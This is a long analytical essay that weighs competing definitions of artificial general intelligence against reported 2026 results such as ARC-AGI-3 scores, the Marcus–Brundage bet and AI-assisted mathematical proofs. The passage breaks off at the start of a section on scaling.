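Psychologists have a technical notion of general intelligence. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and researchers summarize this pattern with a single statistical factor called *g*. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* observes that the debate about AI has mostly ignored this work. The research on *g* partly answers Magnus, because it gives "general intelligence" a measurable meaning among humans. But the pattern comes from comparing people with one another, so it doesn't guarantee that a machine with a high score in mathematics will also be good at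 planning a wedding.

A commenter at Leiter Reports questioned what "it" refers to when we ask whether it is intelligent. It could be GPT-5 as a whole or GPT-5 in one conversation, and the commenter suspected that these boundaries come mostly from companies' marketing. For many purposes the distinction makes little difference, since we can ask what a given model does in a given session. It matters more for memory and learning, where we might judge a single conversation and a whole product differently.

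Chen and colleagues can reply to Magnus that vague concepts still have clear cases. Nobody can say exactly how many hairs a man must lose to be bald, but some men plainly are. They think LLMs are well past the borderline cases. This would be a good answer if LLMs fell a little short of the clear cases in every respect, but it is less persuasive because they are far beyond most people at some tasks and behind children at others. We can't tell from the clear cases how to weigh these strengths against these weaknesses.

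Respondents to the AAAI survey faced the same difficulty. Some of the 76 percent might have expected scaling to produce most of the abilities in Magnus's tangle but answered "unlikely" because they doubted it would produce the rest.

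## How the definition of AGI changes the verdict

The simplest way to reconcile the commentary with the survey is to suppose that AGI meant different things in each. This is plausible because AI researchers have never agreed on a definition. Mitchell (2024), in *Debates on the nature of artificial general intelligence*, wrote that they were still hotly debating what the term means, "or whether it means anything coherent at all". The definitions in use differ in how much they require and in what they measure, so a model can pass one and fail another.

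### Where the term came from

The Chinese news site Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026) recounts the history of the term "artificial general intelligence". By about 2000, people were applying "artificial intelligence" to chess programs, spam filters and the voice guides in shopping malls. In 2001 a group of researchers who wanted to return to the field's original aim of building machines with the full range of human intelligence planned a book about it, but couldn't agree on a title. Shane Legg, who had just finished a master's degree and later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "artificial general intelligence" by email, and the group adopted it in 2002. A few years later the physicist Mark Gubrud said in an online discussion that he had used the term in 1997, which the others checked and confirmed.

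Gubrud's paper on nanotechnology and international security described AI that could acquire general knowledge, reason with it, and replace a human mind in almost any industrial or military operation. Legg's circle cared more about breadth. Ben Goertzel, one of the pioneers, told Musser that "the human level is an arbitrary point", because he and his colleagues expected machines to pass it and keep improving.

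A system's breadth is separate from its level of ability. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who thinks AGI arrived years ago, points out in the same article that a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first LLMs were general but barely articulate. People who define AGI by breadth alone will date it to those early models, but those who also require human-level or superhuman ability will give a later date or say it hasn't arrived.

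### Five definitions

Under the commentary's definition, a model counts as AGI if its abilities have about as much breadth and depth as an individual person's. It doesn't have to set its own goals, learn quickly or remember what it did the day before.

OpenAI's charter defines AGI much more strictly, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The definition dates from at least April 2018, when The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) quoted it. Matching people isn't enough under this definition, and neither is giving excellent advice when asked. It also makes no exception for physical work, so explaining perfectly how to replace a boiler doesn't count as replacing it.

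OpenAI has since become vaguer. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) keeps the company's mission of ensuring that AGI benefits humanity but doesn't define AGI. OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft once contained a clause that the arrival of AGI would trigger, but the two companies replaced it with a fixed term. According to Huxiu, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told journalists in September 2026 that AGI was now more of a mission-level or spiritual concept.

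In 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a scale called Levels of AGI, which rates generality and performance separately. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) summarizes its six levels, which run from level 0, no AI, to level 5, superhuman AI that outperforms every human. A general system is "Emerging" if it is at least as good as an unskilled person, "Competent" if it matches the median skilled adult, and "Virtuoso" if it reaches the 99th percentile. Morris's team rated the chatbots of 2023 as Emerging AGI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) notes that the Competent level corresponds to what most people had previously meant by AGI. Someone using the scale can therefore call ChatGPT a kind of AGI and still say that AGI in the earlier sense hasn't arrived.

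Google DeepMind returned to the subject with *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which says that the lack of empirical grounding makes progress hard to communicate. It proposes a taxonomy of human mental abilities, and an AGI system would need to match humans in all of them.

Hendrycks and colleagues had already done something similar in *A Definition of AGI*, the paper that scored GPT-5 at 57 percent. They require AGI to be at least as versatile and proficient as a well-educated adult. To measure this, they borrowed a theory of human abilities that psychologists built from more than a century of test results. They chose ten abilities, gave each a maximum of 10 points, and required all 100 points for AGI. Their totals for GPT-4 and GPT-5 break down like this:

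| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

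The memory storage tests include recalling an address the user mentioned that morning and formatting a balance sheet to a standard agreed earlier in the week. Both models scored zero. The paper gives no credit for using a very long context or a search tool to get around the problem, and calls such workarounds "capability contortions". GPT-5 also lost points in other categories. Without memory storage, it would have scored 57 out of 90, or 63 percent.

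Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the total can mislead, because a model with 90 points and no lasting memory would be severely impaired. They also acknowledge that their equal weights are a choice. In August 2026 the website for *A Definition of AGI* still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, with no scores for models released that year.

Requiring 100 points is stricter than "well-educated adult" suggests. The sample questions include the shape of a sulfur tetrafluoride molecule and the role of Iran's Guardian Council, and few graduates could answer both. The paper concedes that a full score represents someone who has mastered every area it tests rather than a typical graduate. Chen and colleagues could fairly ask again which human the models have to match.

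François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) instead defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, taking into account what it already knew, how much practice it had, and how different the new task was from earlier ones. Suppose two people reach the same level at a new board game, one after ten games and the other after ten thousand. By Chollet's definition, the first is more intelligent, because "skill is merely the output of the process of intelligence".

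The commentary rejects this idea by comparing fast and slow learners at chess. Joscha Bach, another AGI pioneer, holds a view closer to Chollet's. He told Musser that a truly intelligent system would be more compact than a person and would have read far less.

### One model under all five

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, announced that "AGI has arrived", and Brockman said of AGI, "For me personally, I do think we're there." AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition or a test, and it collects the public evidence about Astra, which makes Astra a convenient example. Astra is seven months newer than the commentary, so if it fails a definition, the LLMs that Chen and colleagues wrote about almost certainly fail it too. Those older LLMs may also fail some definitions that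 Astra meets.

| What the definition requires | Evidence about Astra | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Commentary: breadth and depth comparable to an individual person's | 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4; 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0; results in science, software and professional work | Yes |
| OpenAI charter: high autonomy, and outperforming humans at most economically valuable work | 41.4% on AutomationBench; no reported GDPval result; nothing on most physical work | Not shown, and doubtful |
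| Levels of AGI: at least the median skilled adult across a wide range of non-physical tasks ("Competent") | Expert-level mathematics; no assessment across the full range | Plausible but unproven |
| Hendrycks and colleagues: full marks in ten abilities | No published score; GPT-5 scored zero for storing memories | Probably not |
| Chollet: high efficiency at learning new skills | Fewer actions than the median human on 96% of ARC-AGI-3 levels, after enormous training | Depends on whether training counts |

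These verdicts involve some judgment. FrontierMath Tier 4 contains research-level mathematics and OSWorld tests computer use, so Astra has depth in at least one field and a practical skill that has little to do with it. Together with the ordinary conversation and writing that LLMs already did well, these abilities meet the commentary's standard as written. A critic who thinks performance can't establish intelligence is disputing the standard itself, rather than whether Astra meets it.

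There is less evidence on work. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) reports that OpenAI published no result for Astra on GDPval, the company's own benchmark of professional tasks. The score of 41.4 percent on AutomationBench doesn't show that people do better, because there is no human score to compare it with. The charter's definition looks out of reach because so much economically valuable work involves lifting, driving, cleaning, building and caring for people.

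Astra's memory also seems to be a problem. Huxiu reports that Astra invented its own notation while exploring unfamiliar environments, but discarded it afterwards and couldn't build on it in the next task.

ARC-AGI-3, the benchmark closest to Chollet's idea, puts an AI system in unfamiliar environments without instructions, so it has to discover the goal itself. Astra usually needed fewer actions than the median person, which looks like very efficient learning if only experience during the test counts. But Chollet's definition also counts earlier experience, and Astra's training gave it vastly more than any person has. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, cautions that even a perfect result wouldn't prove that a system was AGI.

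Aguilera Briones tested a slightly different claim in a similar way: that current AI systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. Using evidence from 2024 and 2025, Aguilera Briones found that only definitions based on task performance support the claim. Definitions based on levels, on psychological testing and on learning new skills do not, and the claim remains undecided under the economic definition without evidence that AI is replacing labor. Aguilera Briones did the scoring alone, so the details may be debatable. Still, the result is close to the one for Astra, even though Astra is much more capable than the models in that evidence.

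The definitions can also conflict when applied to people. David Duffy, commenting on Daily Nous, compared LLMs to patients with Korsakoff's syndrome, which damages the ability to form new memories. He didn't think this would stop someone from being generally intelligent, and most people would probably agree. But a patient with severe amnesia would score close to zero for storing memories and couldn't hold down most jobs. This person has general intelligence by the commentary's standard, but a machine with the same abilities would meet neither OpenAI's definition nor the one by Hendrycks and colleagues.

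Huxiu argues that the disagreement itself shows AGI isn't here, because the debate would have stopped if AI had crossed the threshold. This can't be right, because skeptics could then prevent AGI from arriving by continuing to argue. Aguilera Briones explains the disagreement better by treating "intelligence" as partly a term of praise. People who value different things will apply the term differently even when they agree about what a system can do, and better models won't necessarily settle the dispute.

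### Whether both claims can be true

LLMs were clearly among the "current AI approaches" in AAAI's question. If AGI means the same thing in the survey and the commentary, and the commentary is right, those approaches had produced AGI by February 2026 and the doubters' forecast had already failed. The doubters could then defend their forecast only by showing that something other than scaling was responsible for AGI.

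The forecast may have failed before AAAI published it. Chen and colleagues treat ordinary conversation as good evidence of general intelligence, and GPT-4.5 was already passing for human in March 2025. By that standard, most respondents were wrong about programs that many of them were probably using at work, which is more surprising than a wrong forecast. A large majority of AI specialists could be wrong about this, but they more likely had a stricter standard in mind.

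Both claims can be true, but only if the survey's respondents held AGI to a higher standard than the commentary did. If every respondent was thinking of OpenAI's definition, for example, LLMs could have as much general intelligence as an individual person, as the commentary claims, while scaling remained unlikely to produce machines that outperform people at most jobs. If the respondents had used a lower standard of the same kind, any LLM that met the commentary's standard would also have met theirs, and their doubts would have been wrong.

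AAAI's summary of the answers doesn't show whether the questionnaire defined AGI, but indirect evidence suggests that respondents had a demanding definition in mind. They were asked whether scaling would yield AGI, which implies that it didn't exist yet. The 82 percent who favored public ownership of AGI were also probably picturing something much more powerful than the chatbots that private companies had already been selling access to for two years.

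The panel's own writing supports the same conclusion. In its chapter on reasoning, the panel asks whether "AGI-level reasoning" will require breakthroughs beyond both LLMs and traditional symbolic methods. The shortcomings it lists elsewhere include continual learning and long-term planning, neither of which the commentary's standard requires. However, the panel didn't speak for the respondents, who may well have differed in how they defined AGI. If so, the 76 percent combines answers to different questions.

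The best-supported reading is that the commentary's claim and most respondents' doubts are about different things and are compatible. But agreeing on a definition of AGI would not settle the whole dispute. Chen told Johnson that the debate should be about whether LLMs have "the flexible, general competence characteristic of human thought". Marcus and his co-authors say that AGI originally meant "robust, flexible competence" across a wide range of environments and tasks. These descriptions are nearly the same, but the two groups disagree about whether LLMs have this competence.

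### The moving goalposts

Marcus and his co-authors accuse the commentary of weakening the definition until LLMs could meet it. The consultancy Forrester makes the opposite accusation in *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, saying that skeptics, including Marcus, keep raising the standard toward superintelligence. Forrester's own definition, written in August 2025, requires software to pursue goals autonomously and learn new skills. This is stricter than the commentary's definition, but Forrester thinks current AI meets it.

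Musser sees some truth in both accusations. As programs mastered chess, Go and conversation, the field kept redefining what separates humans from machines so that machines still fell short. The leading AI companies are now trying to erase that distinction. Definitions from before 2020 are a useful check, because nobody could have written them to include or exclude the LLMs of 2026.

Turing's 1950 test is the oldest standard and the most favorable to the commentary, since LLMs can pass it. But it is doubtful whether Turing meant it as a definition of general intelligence. Kenny Easwaran observed on Daily Nous that Turing's paper asks whether machines can think, and that the word "intelligence" appears only once after the title.

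Later standards are stricter. Gubrud's 1997 definition requires AI to be able to replace people in nearly all industrial and military operations. In 2005 the computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed an employment test, in which machines must be able to do the jobs people ordinarily do. OpenAI's charter followed in 2018, and Chollet's definition in 2019. The LLMs discussed in the commentary would fail the first three standards, and probably Chollet's too if their training counts as experience.

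Marcus and his co-authors rely mainly on Legg and Marcus Hutter's definition of 2007, which has a precise mathematical form:

intelligence of agent π = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here μ is an environment, which could be anything from a simple guessing game to a stock market. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to earn in that environment, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes it. The formula adds up the agent's success in every computable environment, giving more weight to the simpler ones. It captures the idea of flexible competence very well, but it sets no minimum score for AGI, so it can't show that current LLMs fall short. Nobody can calculate the score exactly either, because no program can work out K for every environment.

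On the whole, the older definitions support the charge that the commentary lowers the standard for AGI. Most of them require a system to act in the world, replace human workers or learn efficiently, and the commentary requires none of these. It gives reasons for leaving them out, but someone who had followed the field since the 1990s would expect "AGI" to include at least some of them.

The critics' account of the term's history is less convincing. They say the original understanding of AGI was broadly stable for many years and that economic definitions are among the recent attempts to weaken it. But Aguilera Briones mentions a survey from about two decades ago that had already collected more than 70 definitions of intelligence. Nilsson's employment test is two years older than Legg and Hutter's formula. Gubrud's description, the earliest known use of the term, is closer to an economic standard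 than to a psychological one. An economic standard is also harder for current LLMs to meet than the commentary's standard.

Forrester's charge against Marcus concerns ten tasks that Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage drew up for a bet. According to AGI Society, they said that completing eight would be strong evidence of general intelligence. Three of the tasks are to write Pulitzer-caliber books, write Oscar-caliber screenplays and make Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries. A system that did the other seven would still need one of these three, and hardly any human could manage even one. Forrester is right that this standard is well beyond human-level intelligence, and it is far beyond the "well-educated adult" in the definition that Marcus helped write.

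But Marcus and Brundage published the list at the end of 2024, so it wasn't a response to Astra. *A Definition of AGI* cites a 2016 paper in which Marcus and others argued, before a model had passed the Turing test, that the field should move beyond it. The AAAI panel's demand for continual learning also has precedents. Goertzel emphasized open-ended learning in 2014, and Chollet made learning the core of his definition in 2019.

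## What AI systems have done since both were published

The claim that AGI had arrived reached a much larger audience in September 2026, when Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia made that claim about GPT-6 Astra.

### The announcements and the reaction

Brockman told reporters at the launch that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". According to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), he expected that in a couple of years people would date AGI's creation to about this time, possibly to this model. He thought it particularly important that Astra could operate a user's computer, filling out forms and working through spreadsheets, often at superhuman speed.

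OpenAI did not officially declare that it had built AGI. *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* (Bauschard, 2026) compares Brockman's remark to dating the start of the smartphone era, which began with a phone that lacked most of the features of today's phones. Nobody can check a claim of this kind until years later. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman also agreed that the meaning of AGI was still unsettled.

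Jensen Huang was less careful in his post of 6 September, which was at least his third announcement of AGI, according to Roytburg's *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (2026). In March he had defined AGI as the ability to create a billion-dollar company, but in September he didn't mention that standard. Nvidia makes the chips on which OpenAI trained Astra, and Gary Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI. He obviously does, although he could still be right. Marcus's better complaint, which Forrester quotes, was that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reports that on the same day OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns.

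Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that he fully expected people to find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney, who studies AI evaluation, said that, on the public evidence, Astra hadn't achieved AGI, because no definition of AGI is stable enough to judge it by. Her reason supports only the weaker conclusion that nobody can say whether Astra is AGI.

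Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, looks for signs of AGI in interest rates. He told Roytburg that each extra percentage point of economic growth should add roughly a point to real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation. If investors expected AI to raise growth to 10 percent a year, real rates would be near 10 percent. Real rates have risen by three to four points since 2021, partly because of spending on data centers, but Astra added little to that rise. This is decent evidence that investors don't expect explosive economic growth. It has less bearing on the commentary, because a system could match an ordinary person at most mental tasks without transforming the economy.

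### Astra against the proposed tests

The AGI Society, which runs an academic conference and journal on AGI, responded to Brockman and Huang on 10 September by comparing Astra's published results with the tests that researchers have proposed since 1950. The society concedes that there is "no generally accepted empirical test for AGI", so the comparison can't settle whether Astra qualifies, but it does show how much of the evidence is missing.

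The society cites no Astra results for the Turing test or the Lovelace Test and relies on evidence from earlier GPT models. The Lovelace Test requires a machine to create something that its designers can't explain from its design. Using earlier models' results is reasonable for the Turing test, since a newer model could probably also pass. But GPT-4.5 passed in San Diego only when researchers told it to play a particular character, so Astra's result would also depend on its instructions.

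According to the society, nobody had directly evaluated Astra on some of the other proposed dimensions of general intelligence. Astra has no body, so it had not been given the Wozniak Coffee Test, in which a machine goes into an unfamiliar house and makes a cup of coffee. The society's list also includes the Robot Student Test, in which a machine attends university and earns a degree, and Nilsson's employment test.

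Most of the available results come from benchmarks. Besides its near-perfect score in research mathematics, Astra scored 57.9 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work through a computer's command line, and, with tools, 57.2 percent on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult expert questions. Few people could come close to the second score, because the questions cover so many specialties. It is good evidence of broad and deep academic knowledge, but a person's daily competence includes much that no exam covers.

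### ARC-AGI-3 and its two scores

The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark consists of small, abstract, turn-based games that are unfamiliar to the player and come without instructions. The player has to discover the goal, learn how the game responds to each action, and plan a way to win.

The score depends on how many actions a system takes compared with people, so a system that wins games by trying everything won't score well. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, without selecting for skill at puzzles, and set the human baseline for each level at the median number of actions among those who completed it.

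When ARC Prize launched the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, every leading AI system it tested scored below 1 percent. Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*, reports that Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 0.50 percent. Later models did no better at first. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives 0.43 percent for GPT-5.5 and 0.18 percent for Opus 4.7. All three models were newer than those Chen and colleagues wrote about.

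Then Astra scored 62.7 percent with one harness and 99.9 percent with another. The first, ARC Prize's standard harness, keeps only the model's own notes between requests, so the model has to work out again anything it didn't write down. The second, called the Provider Adapter, preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next. It also uses compaction, which shortens a long conversation to its essentials so that the model can continue.

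ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores for six settings of reasoning effort, which controls how much the model reasons before it acts:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the adapter, Astra scored almost 97 percent even at the lowest setting, so it could clearly understand the games. Its main difficulty with the standard harness was probably keeping track of what it had already understood.

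OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, put the 99.9 percent score near the top. The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, goes too far in the other direction by crediting only the harness. OpenAI had turned on the same two features, retained reasoning and compaction, for an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Its score on the benchmark's public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, still below the 48 percent OpenAI estimates for the average human tester. Astra's scores come from a different, semi-private set of games, so the comparison is rough, but better memory alone evidently didn't bring the older model to Astra's level.

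People remember their own reasoning from one move to the next, so the score with the adapter is fairer for comparing Astra with a person. The standard harness is fairer for comparing models because it treats every company's model alike. ARC Prize also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the standard conditions.

With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used an average of 51.7 percent fewer actions per level than the human baseline. ARC Prize had wrongly expected people to remain more efficient than AI. Astra cost more than the human testers, however. Its 99.9 percent run cost about $19,000, while ARC Prize paid testers roughly $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses.

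ARC Prize warns, with good reason, that a high score doesn't prove AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite endings, and the same action in the same situation always has the same effect. A person starting a new job can't count on customers or colleagues to respond so consistently.

The earlier scores matter at least as much as Astra's for judging the commentary. If general intelligence includes learning efficiently in unfamiliar situations, scores below 1 percent are strong evidence that the models of February 2026 lacked it, even allowing for the harness. Chen and colleagues can answer that general intelligence doesn't require fast learning, as they did with their two chess masters, but they can't then also use Astra's success as evidence for their February claim.

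### The ten tasks of Marcus and Brundage

*Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* describes a bet between Marcus and Miles Brundage that covers a wider range of work. AI has until the end of 2027 to complete eight of ten tasks, and a panel of judges will decide whether it has. If it succeeds, Marcus will give $2,000 to charity, and if it fails, Brundage will give $20,000. Ten separate specialized systems wouldn't count, but the rules allow some tailoring to each task, with around $1 million in computing and ten person-weeks of effort.

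The judges may not rule until after the deadline, so the right-hand column below is provisional. "Open" means that the benchmark scores and proofs of 2026 don't settle the question, usually because they test something else.

| Task | Human level required | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a new movie, including its twists and jokes | Ordinary adult | Open |
| Answer questions about a new novel that go beyond the literal text | Ordinary adult | Open |
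| Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts | Ordinary adult | Open |
| Learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours | Ordinary adult | Partly shown, on the small games of ARC-AGI-3 |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Expert | Open |
| Reliably write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description | Expert | Partly shown; AI agents have written very large programs, but with flaws |
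| Write Pulitzer-caliber books with little or no human involvement | The most proficient people | Open |
| Write Oscar-caliber screenplays with little or no human involvement | The most proficient people | Open |
| Make Nobel-caliber discoveries with little or no human involvement | The most proficient people | Arguable, because of the proofs described below |
| Convert proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check | The most proficient people | Probably achievable, but the judges may want a formal trial |

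A later note to the bet describes such a trial for the last task, in which a system would have to convert proofs from 20 papers in different areas of mathematics and get all 20 right. The note followed a discussion between Daniel Litt, who had raised concerns about the task, and Ernest Davis, who had framed it.

Halperin told Roytburg that by this standard "we just absolutely have not achieved AGI, even though the models are astounding". GPT-5.6 had recently moved his old iTunes playlists to Spotify, but he had to supervise it for three hours. GPT-5.6 is an older model than Astra, and moving playlists isn't one of the ten tasks, but several of those tasks require the reliability that it lacked here.

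Roytburg uses the list to make "well-educated adult" concrete, and gives an Oscar-caliber screenplay as an example of what such an adult can write. But Marcus and Brundage expected ordinary adults to manage only four of the tasks. A system could have human-level intelligence and still not meet the bet's terms, so a loss for Brundage wouldn't refute the commentary. A win would be strong evidence that AGI existed by the end of 2027, but not that it existed in February 2026.

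Marcus and Brundage left physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, off the list because they didn't want the bet to depend on advances in hardware. A system that did all ten tasks could still fail OpenAI's definition, which has no exception for physical work.

### The proofs of autumn 2026

Chen and colleagues' superhuman level of evidence requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, and they didn't claim that LLMs had reached it. Later that year, AI systems produced results that at least come close to such breakthroughs.

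*AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reports that in June the best model solved six or seven of ten research-level problems in a test called First Proof. In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, which is to determine whether the equations for fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each.

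A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven, followed on 20 November. Levent Alpöge, who had worked on it with Claude for about six weeks, released it without a conventional paper, as a library of Lean code in some 175,000 files and modules. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that the organizations behind Lean and its main mathematical library certified both the proof and the statement of the theorem the next day. Certifying the statement matters because a computer can correctly verify a proof of the wrong theorem. On 23 November Anthropic and OpenAI separately proved that two classes of algebraic problem, VP and VNP, are different, as Leslie Valiant had conjectured in 1979.

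Whether a proof of the Riemann hypothesis is "revolutionary" is partly a matter of taste. The proof answers a question Bernhard Riemann posed in 1859 instead of changing what mathematicians ask. But a person who had found it alone would be among the most celebrated mathematicians in history, and setting the superhuman level any higher would be odd.

However, no AI system is known to have done all this alone. VentureBeat's Carl Franzen concludes that human researchers still set the agenda and supply the initial strategies. In work on the Standard Model of particle physics, for example, the physicist Nathaniel Craig supplied a strategy for refining a lattice (a grid that approximates continuous space and time), and Astra led the detailed proof work. Credit is hard to divide in such cases. A graduate student who did Astra's share would count as intelligent, but the student's supervisor would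 have chosen the problem.

The results also come from different systems. The internal OpenAI model that produced the Navier–Stokes proof was more capable than Astra, which only helped formalize and verify it. As the AGI Society points out, abilities demonstrated across several AI systems don't necessarily belong to any one of them. The Navier–Stokes proof shows what OpenAI could build by September, but it isn't evidence about the models the public was using then, let alone the ones available in February.

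The proofs weaken the critics' case for dismissing AI's mathematical results as quick search and recombination. AI systems may have found the new proofs by recombination, but if recombination can settle a question that mathematicians had failed to settle for more than 160 years, calling it that no longer shows that it is shallow.

Outside mathematics, the evidence is more mixed. VentureBeat describes an 83-page paper on quantum gravity that Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, who works at Stanford and OpenAI, wrote with Astra. Physicists are still arguing about it and have no equivalent of Lean to settle the argument. In *FrontierMat* (2026), a benchmark for materials research, Astra came first among five general-purpose models, but all five failed on the same 129 problems, or 39 percent of the total.

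On 25 November, Shane Legg, who suggested the name "artificial general intelligence", brought forward his forecast for AGI. The proofs evidently impressed people who follow the field closely, but Legg still placed AGI in the future.

### Easy questions

Four days after the Riemann proof appeared, researchers at Google published a benchmark of questions that most people would find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts. One shows a picture of coffee mugs, and the model has to count those in front with no steam rising from them. Another shows a neon sign, and the model has to list the color of the third letter of each word.

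The prompts come in 136 families of four. Each family has an original question and three variations that change details such as the wording, the objects or the layout. This lets Kelly and colleagues distinguish a model that can count mugs from one that happened to get a particular picture right.

On a single try, the five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of the prompts correctly. When Kelly and colleagues required consistently correct answers across repeated attempts and the variations within a family of prompts, the same five averaged 85.8 percent. The best of them, OpenAI's later GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4 percent, as Faisal (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*. When allowed several attempts, each of the five models got every family right at least once.

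Part of the fall from 97 to 86 percent is simple arithmetic. If a model answers each question correctly 97 percent of the time, and its errors are independent, it will answer four in a row correctly with probability

0.97^4 ≈ 0.89

People who were right 97 percent of the time would lose points in the same way. The questions are also unusually hard for AI, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. This makes the scores lower than they would be on a random selection of easy questions.

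Even so, these are strange mistakes for a system that can do research mathematics. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, and more time to reason helped models far less with pictures than with text and symbols. A model that misreads a picture at the start may then reason carefully about the wrong thing.

The commentary's reply that intelligent people also make mistakes is a good answer to anyone who thinks one silly error disproves intelligence. But the results support the worry that an LLM's expert performance is a poor guide to its other abilities. Walsh's prediction also looks fairly likely to hold.

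### The abilities that the doubters called missing

The evidence since the AAAI panel's report is quite different for each ability on its list.

**Planning.** Astra can make and follow plans in small, unfamiliar worlds. When ARC Prize let it write and run code, it built tools for each game, including search algorithms and planners. In one maze game, it started with a pathfinding program, then added programs for combat and for predicting patrol movements as it encountered each. It could revise a plan when the situation changed, which the doubters had thought especially difficult.

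AI systems still struggle with longer projects. Huxiu reports that Astra can work independently for about 12 hours at a 50 percent success rate, but for only 70 minutes at 80 percent. (METR's figure for Mythos Preview in May was 3.1 hours at 80 percent, so the two 80 percent figures probably come from different sets of tasks.) Huxiu also describes a small shop in San Francisco that an AI system ran by itself. The shop lost $62,000 in four months, after the system fell behind on the rent and approved time off too readily.

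The doubters' case remains strongest on continual learning. Astra's results don't show that it keeps a skill after the work is over. It learned the games in ARC-AGI-3 quickly, but it did so within its context, with the help of notes and preserved reasoning. Huxiu observed that Astra invented a notation, then discarded it before the next task. The notation was useful and compact, with one line recording the position of a rotating hub and the lengths of the mechanisms around it, and others listing the exact moves to make next. A person who had invented something like this would probably remember the idea the following week.

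Better software has greatly improved memory within a task. The gap between scores of 62.7 and 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3 comes from what the harness preserves, and the adapter also made runs about 3.7 times faster. This supports the developers who expected to work around the memory problem without changing the model. But remembering one's reasoning for the length of a game is much easier than remembering, six months later, why a customer changed an order. The panel asked for structured memory of particular events, which ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test.

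The evidence on causal reasoning has changed the most. To win at ARC-AGI-3, a system has to intervene in an unfamiliar world, see what happens, and form a model of what causes what. ARC Prize says it designed the benchmark to see whether AI could efficiently build "causal world models", and that "Astra clears this bar." In the maze game, Astra wrote a program to compare its predictions with what it observed.

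A system trained mostly on text can discover causes for itself, at least in a simple world, which some skeptics had thought impossible. Causes in the real world are harder to find. A doctor who wants to know why a patient is tired can't reset the patient and try again, and several causes may be acting at once.

**Physical action.** Astra's progress in using computers doesn't carry over to using hands, because a button on a screen stays where it is and takes no strength to press. The mistakes in Humanity's First Exam also suggest that a robot relying on one of these models to see would sometimes misjudge what was in front of it. The AGI Society includes self-driving cars among the longer-standing tests outside text, and cites published comparisons of Waymo's crash rate with that of human drivers. Those cars show that AI can act in at least one demanding physical setting, but they are specialized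 systems, so they don't show that an LLM could do the same.

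## Whether progress since 2025 came from scaling

The AAAI survey question was about scaling, so the AI systems of 2026 are evidence against the doubters only if scaling produced them. If a new training method produced them instead, the doubters could still have been right about scaling, no matter how capable the systems are.

### What a scaling law predicts

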